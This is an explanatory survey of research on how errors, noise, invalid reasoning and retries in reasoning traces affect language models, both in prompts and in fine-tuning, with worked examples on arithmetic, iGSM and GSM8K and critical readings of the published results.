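# Errors, noise and self-correction in the reasoning traces that language models learn from

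## Reasoning traces and the ways they can be wrong

A language model asked to add two long numbers can state the sum straight away or write out some working first. The written steps between a question and its final answer are called a *trace*. Developers often train models on traces, and many of these traces contain mistakes. Havrilla and Iyer (2024), in *Understanding the Effect of Noise in LLM Training Data*, point out that traces from the internet and traces generated by other models often include irrelevant or inconsistent steps. To find out how much these mistakes matter, researchers damage traces on purpose, or fill them with errors and retries, and then measure what a model still learns.

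Nye, Andreassen and colleagues (2021), in *Show Your Work*, introduced the trace under the name *scratchpad*. Their argument starts from the transformer, the network design behind these models, which passes each token (a word or a fragment of one) through a fixed number of layers. A model that answers immediately therefore uses the same computation on a hard sum as on an easy one of the same length. Writing out steps allows more computation, because each extra token brings another pass through the layers. It also lets the model keep intermediate results for use in later steps. Some writers reserve "scratchpad" for working whose entries are reused in later steps, as *Complex Problem Solving in Large Language Models* (2026) does, and use *chain of thought* for looser step-by-step prose. Experiments on damaged steps include both kinds, so "trace" here covers both.

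### Where a model meets a trace

A trace can reach a model through its prompt, which then contains a few solved examples, or *demonstrations*, followed by a new question. The model continues the pattern without any change to its weights, the numbers that store what it has learned. Nye and colleagues, for example, put four solved polynomial problems before a fifth. The model has already been trained and may know how to do the task, in which case the demonstrations may do little more than show it the expected layout.

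Fine-tuning changes a model's weights. A developer takes a model already trained on a large amount of general text and continues training it on a smaller, specialised dataset. For addition, Nye and colleagues used 100,000 examples.

In pretraining, the weights start from random values, and in experiments on traces the training text often consists only of problems and their solutions. Ye, Xu and colleagues (2024) pretrained their models this way in *Physics of Language Models: Part 2.1* because outsiders cannot tell which maths problems were in an existing model's training data, so a good score might only reflect memorization of a nearly identical question. Whatever a model trained from scratch can do came from its training set. Such models are less realistic, however, because they are small and trained on one narrow kind of problem.

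Reinforcement learning usually comes after these stages. The model then writes its own traces, and a program rewards the ones that end in a correct answer.

### Next-token training

Pretraining and fine-tuning share one objective. The model reads a text up to some point and assigns a probability to every possible next token. The training procedure looks up the token that actually follows and adjusts the weights to make it more probable. For a text with tokens x₁ to x_T, the quantity to minimise is

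L = − Σₜ log p(xₜ | x₁, …, xₜ₋₁),

known as the cross-entropy loss. Cobbe, Kosaraju and colleagues (2021), in *Training Verifiers to Solve Math Word Problems*, fine-tuned their models on this loss over all training tokens, which include the working as well as the answers.

The formula treats true and false steps alike. If a training text has "carry 4" where the correct step is "carry 1", training raises the probability of "carry 4". This seems to imply that a model shown errors will learn to make them, and *Physics of Language Models: Part 2.2* (Ye, Xu and colleagues, 2024) states this same worry before testing it.

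Mistakes also compound. If a model gets each step right with probability 0.98, independently of the others, the probability that a fifteen-step trace has no errors is 0.98¹⁵, or about 74%. *Stream of Search (SoS)* (Gandhi, Lee and colleagues, 2024) describes this as a snowballing of errors. Cobbe and colleagues wrote in 2021 that models generating text step by step have no mechanism for correcting themselves, but the traces of current reasoning models often contain revisions.

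Minimising the loss on text that contains errors does not necessarily lead to bad behaviour, though. A model that perfectly minimises L reproduces the frequencies in its training text. If "carry 1" follows a given line 80% of the time and "carry 4" 20% of the time, the model should assign them probabilities of 0.8 and 0.2. A user who always takes the most probable token will then get "carry 1" every time, while one who samples from these probabilities will get the mistake a fifth of the time. The most probable token can be correct even when half of the continuations are wrong. Ye and colleagues, in Part 2.2, imagine a step with two correct continuations, each with probability 0.25, and eight possible errors, each with probability 0.0625. Taking the most probable token does not avoid errors that are systematic. If every carry were missing from the training set, leaving out the carry would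 be the most probable continuation, and the model would learn to do that.

An experimenter can also keep the wrong tokens in the text but leave them out of the sum L, which is called *loss masking*. The mistake still serves as context for later tokens, but training no longer pushes the model towards writing it. Ye and colleagues ask why, if the masked text teaches only the correct steps, an experimenter shouldn't save space by training on correct steps alone.

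### One sum, six traces

Nye and colleagues illustrate the scratchpad with the sum 29 + 57 = 86, which is small enough to show every important kind of error in a reasoning trace.

| Version | Steps between question and answer | Answer |
|---|---|---|
| Clean | Units: 9 + 7 = 16, write 6, carry 1. Tens: 2 + 5 + 1 = 8, write 8, carry 0. | 86 |
| Local noise | Units: 9 + 7 = 16, write 6, carry **4**. Tens: 2 + 5 + 1 = 8, write 8, carry 0. | 86 |
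| Propagating noise | Units: 9 + 7 = 16, write 6, carry **4**. Tens: 2 + 5 + **4** = **11**, write **1**, carry **1**. | **116** |
| Swapped | Units: 4 + 8 = 12, write 2, carry 1. Tens: 3 + 1 + 1 = 5, write 5, carry 0. | 86 |
| Scrambled | carry 8 , = 5 Tens: write + 1 . 16 9 carry , + 0 2 = , 6 write 8 . + Units: 7 , 1 | 86 |
| Retried | Units: 9 + 7 = 16, write 6, carry **4**. Wrong, go back. Units: 9 + 7 = 16, write 6, carry 1. Tens: 2 + 5 + 1 = 8, write 8, carry 0. | 86 |

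The two noisy versions contain the same error, a 4 in place of a 1, and differ only in when it happens. With *local noise*, a program computes the whole trace correctly and then changes a digit. The tens line still adds 1, and the answer stays correct unless the changed digit is in the answer itself. With *propagating noise*, the digit changes while the program is still computing, so every later line builds on the wrong digit. Havrilla and Iyer call these static and dynamic noise.

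The difference between local and propagating noise should matter to a model in training. In the locally noisy trace, the correct token where the carry has to appear in the tens line is 1. The earlier "carry 4" suggests the wrong token, but the 16 just before it suggests the right one, and a transformer can use both. Training on many such traces would favour looking back past the damaged digit. In the trace with propagating noise, the next token is 4, so the loss rewards copying the error, and nothing later in the trace repairs it.

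A *swapped trace* comes from a different problem, here 34 + 18. Its lines are all true and its layout is perfect, but a reader could not get 86 from it. A *scrambled trace* keeps every number and word of the right trace but puts them out of order. Puduppully, Iyer and colleagues (2026) use both kinds in *Correct Answers, Invalid Traces*. They scramble traces to different degrees, starting with the opening sentences and leaving the rest readable. For some swapped traces, they match the number of operations in the real solution so that the length is right.

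The last row is an example of *retry data*, in which a wrong step is immediately followed by a retraction and the right step. In Part 2.2, Ye and colleagues use a more abrupt version that breaks off the wrong step before any calculation and inserts a single special token meaning "go back".

### Valid traces and right answers

*Trace validity* means that every step follows from the problem and earlier steps. Both valid and invalid traces can end in a right or wrong final answer.

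| | Answer right | Answer wrong |
|---|---|---|
| **Trace valid** | The clean trace, then "86" | The clean trace, then "68", the digits copied in the wrong order |
| **Trace invalid** | The swapped trace, then "86" | The trace with propagating noise, then "116" |

The bottom left cell, a correct answer with an invalid trace, causes most of the problems. A model can produce this result when two errors cancel, when a later step multiplies a wrong value by zero, or when it works out the answer internally without using the written steps. Cobbe and colleagues warned that some solutions reach the correct answer through flawed reasoning, and a grader who looks only at answers will count these as successes. Puduppully and colleagues stress that an invalid trace also does not show that the model did no useful reasoning internally.

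Copying slips and lenient checkers can put traces in the top right cell, even though a derivation with no faulty step should reach the correct answer. Puduppully and colleagues give an example from a word problem about animals in a zoo enclosure. The last step should multiply the number of each animal by the number of bones in that animal and add the products. The model's trace uses the right six quantities but swaps the bone counts for the crocodiles and the lizards. The checking program verifies which quantities a step uses and whether its arithmetic is correct, but not how the step combines them, so the trace passes with an answer of 22 instead of 20. "Valid" in a published figure therefore means valid according to a particular checker.

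Retried traces don't fit the table well. Read literally, the example above contains a false line. It is valid if we ignore the retracted lines, and this reading is more useful because the retraction is part of what a model is supposed to learn from the trace.

### What to compare a damaged trace with

The accuracy of a model trained on damaged traces means little by itself. Comparing it with the accuracy of a model trained on clean traces for the same problems shows how much the damage reduced accuracy.

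The *no-trace baseline* is a model trained to give the answer directly, with no intermediate steps: "29 + 57 =" and then "86". It matters more than its plainness suggests. Take some invented figures. A model trained on clean traces scores 95%, a model trained on damaged ones scores 70%, and a headline announces that damaged traces still work. If the no-trace baseline scores 20%, the headline is fair. The share of the clean trace's benefit that survives the damage is

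(damaged − none) / (clean − none) = (70 − 20) / (95 − 20),

or two thirds. If the no-trace baseline scores 75%, the same formula gives (70 − 75) / (95 − 75), which is minus one quarter. The damaged traces then did harm, and the 70% reflects problems that the model could solve without any working. Easy problems invite this misreading. Many models can add 29 and 57 in one go, so nobody learns much about traces by spoiling the trace for that sum and finding that the answer is still 86.

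Even if a damaged trace beats no trace at all, its content may not be the reason, because extra tokens bring extra passes through the network whatever they contain. A third comparison therefore replaces the trace with meaningless filler of equal length, such as a row of dots. *Let's Think Dot by Dot* (2024), by Jacob Pfau, William Merrill and Samuel Bowman, trains models on traces of this kind. *Reading Between the Dots* (2026) uses the term filler-token computation for reasoning over such tokens, whether they are dots or a count up from 1. Puduppully and colleagues place their swapped traces between filler and a real trace, because a swapped trace has the form of a solution but belongs to another problem. If swapped traces did no better than dots, the form alone would add no benefit.

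The score a model can get by guessing also varies by task. Answers in the task that Puduppully and colleagues use run from 0 to 22, so a random guess is right about 4.3% of the time (1 in 23). But the answer is 0 in between 14% and 16% of the problems, because any product that includes a zero is zero. A model that always answers 0 therefore scores about 15%, and a score near that level shows no skill.

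What the experimenter holds equal also matters. Traces with retries are longer than clean ones, so if two models train on the same number of tokens, as in Part 2.2, the one with retry data trains on fewer problems. Any advantage it has comes despite seeing fewer problems.

### The recurring tasks

**Digit arithmetic** is the simplest setting. Havrilla and Iyer generate traces with a program that carries out the schoolbook procedures for addition, subtraction, multiplication and division and logs each change in a variable, such as the two digits, their sum, the carry or the result so far. They generate traces for finding the median of a list in the same way. Because a program writes every line, the experimenter can introduce errors at a chosen rate and knows where each one is.

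**iGSM** is a generator of synthetic grade-school word problems, introduced by Ye and colleagues in Part 2.1. Each sentence of a problem defines one quantity, in shuffled order, and the question asks for another. Behind the text lies a *dependency graph*, a diagram with an arrow from each quantity to every quantity that needs it. Puduppully and colleagues print a very short specimen. Each Newt Nook has 13 Gila monsters. Its number of skinks is 4 more than its number of Gila monsters. How many animals does a Newt Nook have? In the generator's format the trace would run:

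> Define Newt Nook's Gila Monster as a; so a = 13. Define Newt Nook's Skink as b; so b = 4 + a = 4 + 13 = 17. Define Newt Nook's Animal as c; so c = a + b = 13 + 17 = 7.

The answer is 7 because all arithmetic is modulo 23. Each operation keeps only the remainder after division by 23, and 30 leaves 7. This keeps the numbers small, so failures come from the reasoning rather than from long multiplication. The problem does not define "animals", so the model has to know that skinks and Gila monsters are animals and add up their numbers. Longer problems may also include quantities that the question does not need.

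The measure of difficulty is *op*, the number of operations in the necessary calculation. Setting a constant, copying a value, and adding, subtracting or multiplying two values each count as one operation, so the Newt Nook problem has an op of 3. In the medium version of iGSM, models train on problems with op up to 15 and are tested on problems with op from 20 to 23. The test problems are *out of distribution*, meaning of a kind absent from training. In the hard version, models train on problems with op up to 21 and are tested on problems with op up to 32.

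Since the generator keeps the graph, a program can check a model's trace step by step. It tests whether every name has an earlier definition, each step uses the inputs that the graph prescribes, the arithmetic holds modulo 23, and the trace ends at the quantity to be solved for. According to Part 2.2, the most common reasoning mistake is to start on a quantity too early. In the Newt Nook problem, that would mean defining the animals before the skinks. An experimenter can plant such a mistake automatically.

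**GSM8K**, from Cobbe and colleagues at OpenAI, contains about 8,500 human-written grade-school math problems with solutions in ordinary prose. Each problem takes two to eight steps to solve. In one, Beth bakes four batches of two dozen cookies and shares them equally among 16 people. The solution is that she bakes 8 dozen cookies, which is 96, so each person gets 6. The language is far more natural than in iGSM, but no program can reliably judge whether a solution is valid, so most studies that use GSM8K score only the final number.

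**Countdown** is a number game in which the player combines a set of numbers by addition, subtraction, multiplication and division to reach a target. Under the rules in *To Backtrack or Not to Backtrack* (2025), the player must use each number exactly once. Gandhi and colleagues use four numbers and targets from 10 to 100. The player first picks one of six pairs and one of four operations, which gives 24 options. The second move has 12 options and the third has 4, so there are 24 × 12 × 4 = 1,152 possible paths.

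A Countdown trace can record either the winning moves alone or the whole search. *A Measure-Theoretic Analysis of Reasoning in Transformers* (2026) gives an example with the numbers 2, 3 and 5 and the target 10. The search starts with 2 × 5 = 10, but this leaves the 3 unused, and adding or subtracting it gives 13 or 7. The search then backs up and tries 2 × 3 = 6, from which it reaches only 11 and 1. It backs up again and finds the solution, 2 + 3 = 5 and 5 + 5 = 10. A clean trace would contain only those last two steps. The full trace also includes the dead ends, but all of its arithmetic is correct, so a dead end is a different kind of fault from an arithmetic error such as writing a 4 in place of a carried 1.

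## Prompts whose worked examples reason invalidly

Damaged traces are easiest to test in the prompt, because this requires no training. Wang, Min and colleagues (2022), in *Towards Understanding Chain-of-Thought Prompting*, tested demonstrations with invalid reasoning and found that accuracy fell much less than one would expect.

They took two published prompts, one with eight solved arithmetic problems and one with four solved factual questions. In each demonstration they kept the question and the opening sentences, which restate its facts, and rewrote the later steps by hand. In one problem, Leah has 32 chocolates, her sister has 42, and they eat 35. A valid trace adds 32 and 42 to get 74, then subtracts 35 to get 39. The rewritten trace works out that the sister had 10 more chocolates than Leah, adds the 35 they ate to get 45, and subtracts 6, a number that isn't in the problem, to reach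 39. A factual demonstration asks for the grandchild of Dambar Shah. Its rewritten trace goes from Shah to the kingdom he ruled, then to the kingdom's founder, and then to one of the founder's children, whose name matches the correct answer.

Wang and colleagues tested these prompts on 800 problems from GSM8K and on Bamboogle, a set of 125 factual questions that require combining several facts. Their main model was text-davinci-002, an OpenAI model with 175 billion parameters. As a baseline, they used demonstrations that gave only the answers. On GSM8K the model scored 15.4% with answers only, 48.5% with valid traces and 39.5% with invalid ones. On Bamboogle, where the score measures overlap with the correct answer, the figures were 20.6, 45.2 and 39.4.

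Wang and colleagues summarise this as keeping over 80 to 90% of the performance, and 39.5 is indeed 81% of 48.5. But the model scores 15.4% without any traces, so the share of the benefit that remains on GSM8K is (39.5 − 15.4) / (48.5 − 15.4), or 73%. On Bamboogle it is 76%. Both shares are still large, given that the demonstrations don't correctly solve their problems.

The model did not copy the invalid reasoning either. When it reached a correct answer, its trace was almost always valid, and its mistakes were of the same kinds as with valid demonstrations. Wang and colleagues therefore doubt that the two prompts differ systematically, but their own counts suggest that they do. The model solved 196 of the 800 problems with only one of the two prompts, 134 with the valid demonstrations and 62 with the invalid ones. If the prompts were equally good, the expected split would be 98 to 98, with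 a standard deviation of 7, so chance is a poor explanation for the nine-point loss.

### Relevance and order

If the logic of a demonstration matters so little, some other property must make it effective. Wang and colleagues tested two, relevance and coherence. A trace is *relevant* if it uses the numbers and people in the question, and *coherent* if no step depends on a later one. Starting from the valid demonstrations, they removed each property separately from the numbers and from the wording. For example, they removed relevance from the wording of Leah's problem by putting her numbers into a solution about a woman called Patricia who wants to donate some of her hair.

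They also ran every version of the prompt on text-davinci-003, an improved version of the first model, and on Google's PaLM and Flan-PaLM. Flan-PaLM is PaLM with further training that included traces for arithmetic and factual questions. The table gives accuracy on GSM8K in percent.

| Demonstrations | text-davinci-002 | text-davinci-003 | PaLM | Flan-PaLM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answers only | 15.4 | 15.2 | 15.0 | 21.8 |
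| Valid traces | 48.5 | 54.5 | 37.0 | 63.8 |
| Invalid reasoning | 39.5 | 51.5 | 31.8 | 64.4 |
| Numbers out of order | 35.8 | 50.4 | 33.5 | 65.8 |
| Wording out of order | 25.8 | 41.9 | 21.9 | 63.9 |
| Both out of order | 23.1 | 31.0 | 24.1 | 64.2 |
| Irrelevant numbers | 27.5 | 47.2 | 21.2 | 64.6 |
| Irrelevant wording | 32.8 | 51.8 | 20.4 | 64.9 |
| Both irrelevant | 11.0 | 16.2 | 16.4 | 64.5 |

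For the first three models, scrambling the order or making the whole trace irrelevant lowers performance far more than invalid reasoning does. With completely irrelevant traces, text-davinci-002 does worse than with no traces. Wang and colleagues read 20 of the solutions it wrote in this condition and found that 15 strayed from the question, often to stock subjects such as cats and dogs or passengers on buses.

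The evidence on order is clearer than the evidence on relevance, because shuffling the steps of a demonstration doesn't change its correct final answer, 39 in Leah's problem. Replacing the numbers does. Her solution then starts from 19, 31 and 29 and ends in 21, which is wrong for the question above it. The model sees eight questions followed by solutions and answers to other problems, and going off topic is a reasonable continuation of that pattern. Irrelevant wording leaves the answer correct and causes a much smaller loss for both OpenAI models. With text-davinci-003, the loss is no worse than the loss from invalid reasoning.

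### Other tasks and smaller errors

Three months earlier, Madaan and Yazdanbakhsh (2022), in *Text and Patterns*, had tried gentler changes, mainly on the 62-billion-parameter PaLM. Replacing the numbers in GSM8K demonstrations with Greek letters lowered accuracy from 27.37% to 25.70%. Removing only the equations lowered it to 21.46%, and keeping only the equations lowered it to 10.01%, no better than demonstrations that gave only answers. Wang and colleagues object that many of the altered traces are still correct, because the question changes along with the trace.

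That objection does not apply to another of their tests, which puts false statements into the demonstrations, such as 5 + 3 = 7 or a date four days later when the text says two days. The table shows the percentage of problems solved.

| Task | Answers only | Correct traces | Traces with false statements |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 10.11 | 27.37 | 24.39 |
| Working out dates | 31.61 | 45.18 | 44.84 |
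| Sorting numbers | 46.0 | 60.6 | 64.80 |
| Plausible sports sentences | 71.08 | 93.67 | 46.02 |

The sports task asks whether a sentence such as "Jamal Murray was perfect from the line" is plausible. In a correct trace, Murray plays basketball and being perfect from the line is part of basketball, so the answer is yes. The false version swaps in another sport, such as soccer, and accuracy drops below chance. Madaan and Yazdanbakhsh suspect that the model actively produces wrong answers here. One possible reason is that the false traces teach a different rule. If a demonstration assigns the player to basketball and the phrase to soccer but the answer is still yes, the model could learn that mismatched sports mean yes. A wrong sum in a word problem is less likely to suggest another rule.

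Critics of these two studies said that the tasks were few and fairly easy. In response, Schaeffer, Pistunova and colleagues (2023), in *Invalid Logic, Equivalent Gains*, used BIG-Bench Hard, a collection of 23 tasks on which the best reported models had scored below the average human rater. They tested one model, OpenAI's Codex, with three demonstrations and roughly 200 to 250 questions per task. In the invalid trace for one Boolean logic demonstration, "not not True" becomes "not True" because English supposedly doesn't permit multiple negatives. Averaged over all tasks, prompts with valid traces scored highest, those with invalid traces scored slightly lower, and both scored higher than prompts with answers alone. The results varied widely between tasks, and no kind of prompt was best on all of them.

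While preparing the prompts, Schaeffer and colleagues also found small errors in at least three of the published "valid" prompts. Researchers had been using these prompts for some time without noticing. One arithmetic trace turns −41 into −61 without explanation, then multiplies it by −3 to get 123. The correct product would be 183, but 123 is the right answer to the original problem.

Jin, Yu and colleagues (2024) argue in *The Impact of Reasoning Step Length on Large Language Models* that the length of the trace is what matters. They added steps to demonstrations without adding information, for instance by restating the question or checking the answer, and accuracy on GSM8K rose from 64.7% to 70.1%. On SingleEq, a set of simpler problems, it fell from 92.1% to 89.0%. They also report that wrong traces still work if they are long enough, but their printed example supports this only weakly,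 because it contains the slip 10 + 8 = 48 and the next sentence gives the sum correctly as 10 + 38 = 48.

### Prompts in which errors do matter

The strongest contrary results come from *Can Language Models Perform Robust Reasoning in Chain-of-thought Prompting with Noisy Rationales?* (Zhou, Tao and colleagues, 2024), which keeps every correct step and inserts extra lines between them, a form of local noise. Some are true but irrelevant, such as a list of the Earth's oceans in the middle of a sum, and others are on topic but wrong.

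One of their tasks is addition in base 9, which uses only the digits 0 to 8. To add 86 and 57, a correct trace starts with 6 + 7 = 13, subtracts 9, writes 4 and carries 1. The noisy version inserts "13 + 8 = 21" after the first sum, then continues from 13 without using the result. A clean trace has eight steps, and the experimenters added two, four or six more. They tested GPT-3.5 with three demonstrations.

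| Base-9 addition, accuracy in percent | Two extra lines | Four | Six |
|---|---|---|---|
| Irrelevant lines | 39.3 | 30.3 | 26.6 |
| Mistaken lines | 23.2 | 10.1 | 6.0 |

The model scored 46.4% with clean demonstrations. Taking a majority vote over several sampled traces raised this to 61.5%, but voting barely helped when the demonstrations had six mistaken lines, reaching a score of 7.5%.

The loss from irrelevant lines agrees with Wang and colleagues, since those lines, such as a list of oceans, contain nothing false. But the same number of mistaken lines lowered accuracy far more, so here the model was sensitive to what the errors were about. The same holds for a task on family relationships, where accuracy fell from 45.7% to 41.4% with the largest number of irrelevant lines and to 28.3% with the largest number of mistaken ones. It doesn't hold for translating instructions into sequences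 of commands, where each kind of noise lowered the score from 32.7% to about 23%.

Base-9 addition may suffer so much more than GSM8K because models see far less of it in training and so may depend more on the demonstrations. The kind of noise may also matter. Leah's invalid trace runs smoothly from one step to the next, while Zhou and colleagues interrupt theirs with calculations that don't contribute to the answer. A model that imitates these interruptions may then continue its own calculation from the wrong number.

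Contrastive prompts also suggest that models respond to errors in demonstrations. In *Contrastive Chain-of-Thought Prompting*, Chia, Chen and colleagues (2023) gave GPT-3.5-Turbo a correct explanation of each example, followed by one labelled as wrong. They made the wrong explanations by automatically shuffling the numbers and names in the correct ones. Accuracy rose from 69.2% with correct explanations alone to 79.0% on GSM8K, and from 40.8% to 56.8% on Bamboogle. Chia and colleagues argue that ordinary demonstrations don't show a model which mistakes to avoid.

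The gains are large, but they don't establish that the model learned from the errors, and the preliminary tests make this doubtful. Of the five sorts of wrong explanation tested, the largest gain on GSM8K, to 80.2%, came from irrelevant wording, such as a sentence about Patricia's hair in a problem about chocolates. A model is unlikely to make that mistake, so a warning against it should be useless. Explanations with plausible but invalid logic, which resemble real mistakes, helped least, at 76.0%. The contrastive prompts are also longer and contain twice as many explanations as the ordinary ones, and the main comparison doesn't include a prompt with two correct explanations or one with only the wrong explanation. The ordinary prompt was also a weak baseline. On SVAMP and ASDIV, two other sets of arithmetic problems, it did worse than a prompt with no explanation.

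### The demonstration and the model's own steps

All these experiments damage the traces that a model reads. *Deciphering the Factors Influencing the Efficacy of Chain-of-Thought* (Prabhakar, Griffiths and McCoy, 2024) tested the effect of those traces separately from the effect of the traces the model then writes. The task is to decode a word in which every letter has moved a fixed number of places along the alphabet. With a shift of 13, "stay" becomes "fgnl". GPT-4 scored zero for most shifts when it had to answer directly, and 32% on average when it decoded one letter at a time.

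One version of the prompt replaces the decoded letters in the demonstration with random ones. The trace for "fgnl" lists w, a, b and i, but still concludes that the word is "stay". In another version, the instructions describe a shift of 13 letters while the example uses 14. Neither change made much difference to GPT-4's accuracy.

To damage GPT-4's own steps, the researchers told it to go through the letters as before but to write an asterisk in place of each decoded letter. One version of this prompt first shows the full, correct working and asks the model to keep thinking about the letter behind each asterisk. Accuracy fell to roughly the level of answering directly. GPT-4 could therefore manage with a false demonstration, but not without writing down its intermediate results, even when the demonstration was correct.

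Reasoning steps can be useful without being fully correct. When GPT-4 decoded common English words from a cipher with a shift of 13, the letters in its steps spelled the right word for only 16 words out of 100, yet its final answer was right for 70. If the steps give S, T, A, Z, for example, the model can correct the result to "stay". With nonsense words, which are harder to correct this way, 16 spellings were again right but only 26 final answers were. A shift of 13 is also the most common one online, so the model may have partly memorized how to decode it. But with a shift of 4, which is much rarer, it still gave the right answer for 34 common words that its steps had misspelled. The steps need to be close enough to correct to be useful, and how close depends on what else the model has learned.

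### Does validity not matter?

The demonstrations in Wang and colleagues' experiments were only partly invalid, so the results don't establish that the validity of a trace does not matter, which is the lesson people take from them. In all eight of the rewritten arithmetic traces, every equation is correct. Most of the numbers come from the question, the steps follow a natural order, and seven of the eight traces end in the right answer, but the traces lack a sensible reason for each operation. Schaeffer and colleagues' Boolean trace is even less invalid, with one absurd rule between correct statements about brackets and operators. Right answers don't seem to be essential, however, because two of the four factual demonstrations end in wrong ones and most of the benefit on Bamboogle remained.

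The slogan also holds only if the loss from invalid reasoning is negligible. It was nearly so for text-davinci-003 on GSM8K, at three points. But the loss was more than a quarter of the benefit for text-davinci-002, and it exceeded the whole benefit on the sports task. On base-9 addition, mistaken lines brought the model's accuracy close to zero.

A negligible drop in performance from invalid demonstrations is evidence about learning only if the model had something to learn from them. A model that can already do the task may give the same answers whatever the demonstrations contain. A result about demonstrations also doesn't automatically apply to other traces. The cipher study shows that it fails for the steps a model writes itself, and there is no reason to expect it to hold in training, where the loss rewards a model for reproducing each wrong step. Evidence about training has to come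 from experiments that fine-tune models on wrong traces. Havrilla and Iyer did this and also prompted GPT-4 with noisy arithmetic procedures.

### The demonstration as a format signal

Wang and colleagues favour the explanation that the model learned to reason during its earlier training, from text that was mostly sound, and that the demonstration only shows it what the task is and that the answer should come with steps. Validity would then matter a great deal in the training text but not in the prompt, which would explain why the model writes valid traces after reading invalid ones. They point out that the model would have failed if the task had been to reason the way the demonstrations do.

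Comparing PaLM with Flan-PaLM, the same model after training on traces for these tasks, comes closest to a controlled test. Completely irrelevant demonstrations lowered PaLM's score on GSM8K by 20.6 points but did not lower Flan-PaLM's. Yet Flan-PaLM scored only 21.8% when the demonstrations gave bare answers, against about 64% with traces of any kind, including irrelevant ones. It used the traces only as a cue to write out its steps. An instruction can also serve as the cue. On GSM8K, Jin and colleagues got 30.4% with no cue, 64.1% by adding "Let's think step by step", and 64.7% with hand-written demonstrations. In the cipher study, too, GPT-4 already had most of the skill that the demonstration was supposed to teach, since it was almost perfect on an equivalent puzzle with numbers in place of letters.

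The sports results fit this explanation less well. PaLM could already judge 71% of the sentences correctly without traces, so if it took only the format from its demonstrations, it should have ignored the false traces. The false traces may have signalled the wrong task, but if that counts, "signalling the task" covers almost anything a demonstration might teach, and the explanation becomes hard to refute.

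None of these experiments used a reasoning model in the current sense, meaning one trained by reinforcement learning to write a long trace before answering. Such a model needs no cue to write steps. Prabhakar and colleagues saw the same behavior in Llama 3.1, which wrote out its reasoning even when the prompt contained none. If the format explanation is right, reasoning models should behave like Flan-PaLM on familiar tasks, with valid and invalid demonstrations making equally little difference. The results from 2022 to 2024 don't show whether they do. More recent work on small ordinary models supports the idea that a model's prior knowledge influences its trace. In *Unveiling Confirmation Bias in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, Wan, Jia and Li (2025) measured how confident Mistral-7B was in each possible answer to a commonsense question before it wrote any steps. When it was confident, it tended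 to write a shorter trace that supported the answer it already preferred, whether or not that answer was right. They used no demonstrations, so the study did not test invalid ones.

A task absent from models' training data could help decide between the explanations. An experimenter could invent an arithmetic operation and give its rule only through demonstrations, some with valid traces, some with fluent but invalid ones, and some with answers alone. If the model merely needs a signal to use a skill it already has, invalid traces should fail here and valid ones should work much better. If the model learns only form from a trace, the two should work equally well. Base-9 addition is only a partial test, because the questions name the base and models have been trained on text about number bases. Training a model from scratch can rule out prior skill with more confidence, and fine-tuning on damaged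 traces offers a different check.

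## Fine-tuning on exact procedures with noise added to the steps

In experiments on arithmetic, errors that don't spread to later steps did less harm in fine-tuning than in a prompt, even though training on a wrong step makes a model more likely to write it. Havrilla and Iyer fine-tuned a small model on addition traces in which 70% of the digits were wrong, and it learned to add perfectly. When they put the same kind of noisy traces in GPT-4's prompt, its accuracy fell towards zero.

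### The traced integer

Havrilla and Iyer built their generator around the *traced integer*, a software object that behaves like a non-negative whole number and logs the calculations that use it. For 5 + 6, the trace starts with the two numbers, a result of 0 and a carry of 0. It then lists the digits 5 and 6, their sum 11, the new result 1, the new carry 1 and the final result 11. Adding lines of program code to the traces lowered accuracy.

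The experimenter can also hide parts of the log. A multiplication trace includes only the result of each addition inside it, not the working, because the full log would be too long for training. The model therefore has to learn to produce each result in a single step.

The model was Pythia-410m, an open language model with 410 million parameters. For each task, it was trained for ten passes over 20,000 examples and tested on 1,000 problems. Numbers had up to ten digits in addition and subtraction, and up to five in multiplication and division. Another task was to find the median of up to ten numbers. The trace sorts the list and takes the middle number, or averages the middle two if the list has an even length. The table gives accuracy without noise, in percent.

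| Task | Answers only | Clean traces |
|---|---|---|
| Addition | 97.2 | 100 |
| Subtraction | 97.9 | 100 |
| Multiplication | 39.6 | 90.7 |
| Division | 75.7 | 92.5 |
| All four operations mixed | 60.4 | 95.8 |
| Median | 30.6 | 97.0 |

The answer-only models did much worse on the harder tasks, even after 100 training passes, but they reached 97.2% accuracy on addition. High accuracy after training on noisy addition traces is therefore impressive only if the same noise hurts a model trained on answers alone.

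Two separate settings control the share of training examples that contain any noise and the intensity of the noise within those examples. With a share of 0.5 and an intensity of 0.7, half of the traces are clean, and in the other half each digit changes with probability 0.7. The noise can also change the final answer, but never the question.

### Changed digits and missing lines

With local noise, the model learned addition perfectly at every intensity up to 70%, even when every training trace was noisy. It failed completely only when every trace was noisy and 90% of the digits were wrong. Havrilla and Iyer say accuracy starts to fall at 75% in one passage and at 80% in another. Answer-only training was far less robust to noise, and its accuracy fell linearly to zero as the share of noisy examples rose to 100%. The intensity of the noise made little difference there.

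Performance on the other tasks broke down earlier and unevenly. The model trained to find medians was largely unaffected with 25% of digits changed, but at higher intensities its accuracy dropped to about 50%, mostly because it got lists of even length wrong. It could still sort a list and copy out the middle number, but it could no longer average two numbers, which requires halving their sum. In the mixed arithmetic task, most failures came from the unwritten additions and subtractions inside multiplication and division traces. Noise caused the most errors where a single line of the trace skipped the most intermediate work.

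Havrilla and Iyer also tried deleting lines at random instead of changing digits. For addition, accuracy was 0.60 when every trace had lost about 75% of its lines, but 0.91 when all the lines were deleted. An incomplete trace can therefore be worse than no trace, even if every line that remains is true. With no trace, the model is trained only on answers, which works well for addition. When most lines are deleted, the gaps differ from trace to trace, so the model can't predict which step should come next. For medians, accuracy was lowest when about 50% of the lines were deleted.

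### The most likely digit

A short calculation, which Havrilla and Iyer do not make, shows why a model can learn from traces that are mostly wrong. Suppose that each digit changes with probability q, and that a changed digit is equally likely to become any of the other nine. The right digit then appears with probability 1 − q, and each wrong digit with probability q/9. The right digit is the most likely one as long as

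1 − q > q/9, or q < 0.9.

At 70% noise, the right digit appears 30% of the time and each wrong digit only 7.8% of the time. At 90%, all ten digits are equally common, so the trace contains no information, and the model failed completely. Accuracy starts to fall a little earlier because the right digit's lead may become too small to detect from 20,000 examples.

The calculation depends on how the model chooses each digit. A model that fits these traces well gives the right digit a probability of only 0.3. If it sampled from these probabilities, it would get a ten-digit answer entirely right about six times in a million. Perfect accuracy is realistic only if the model always, or almost always, writes the most probable digit. Havrilla and Iyer do not state which method they used.

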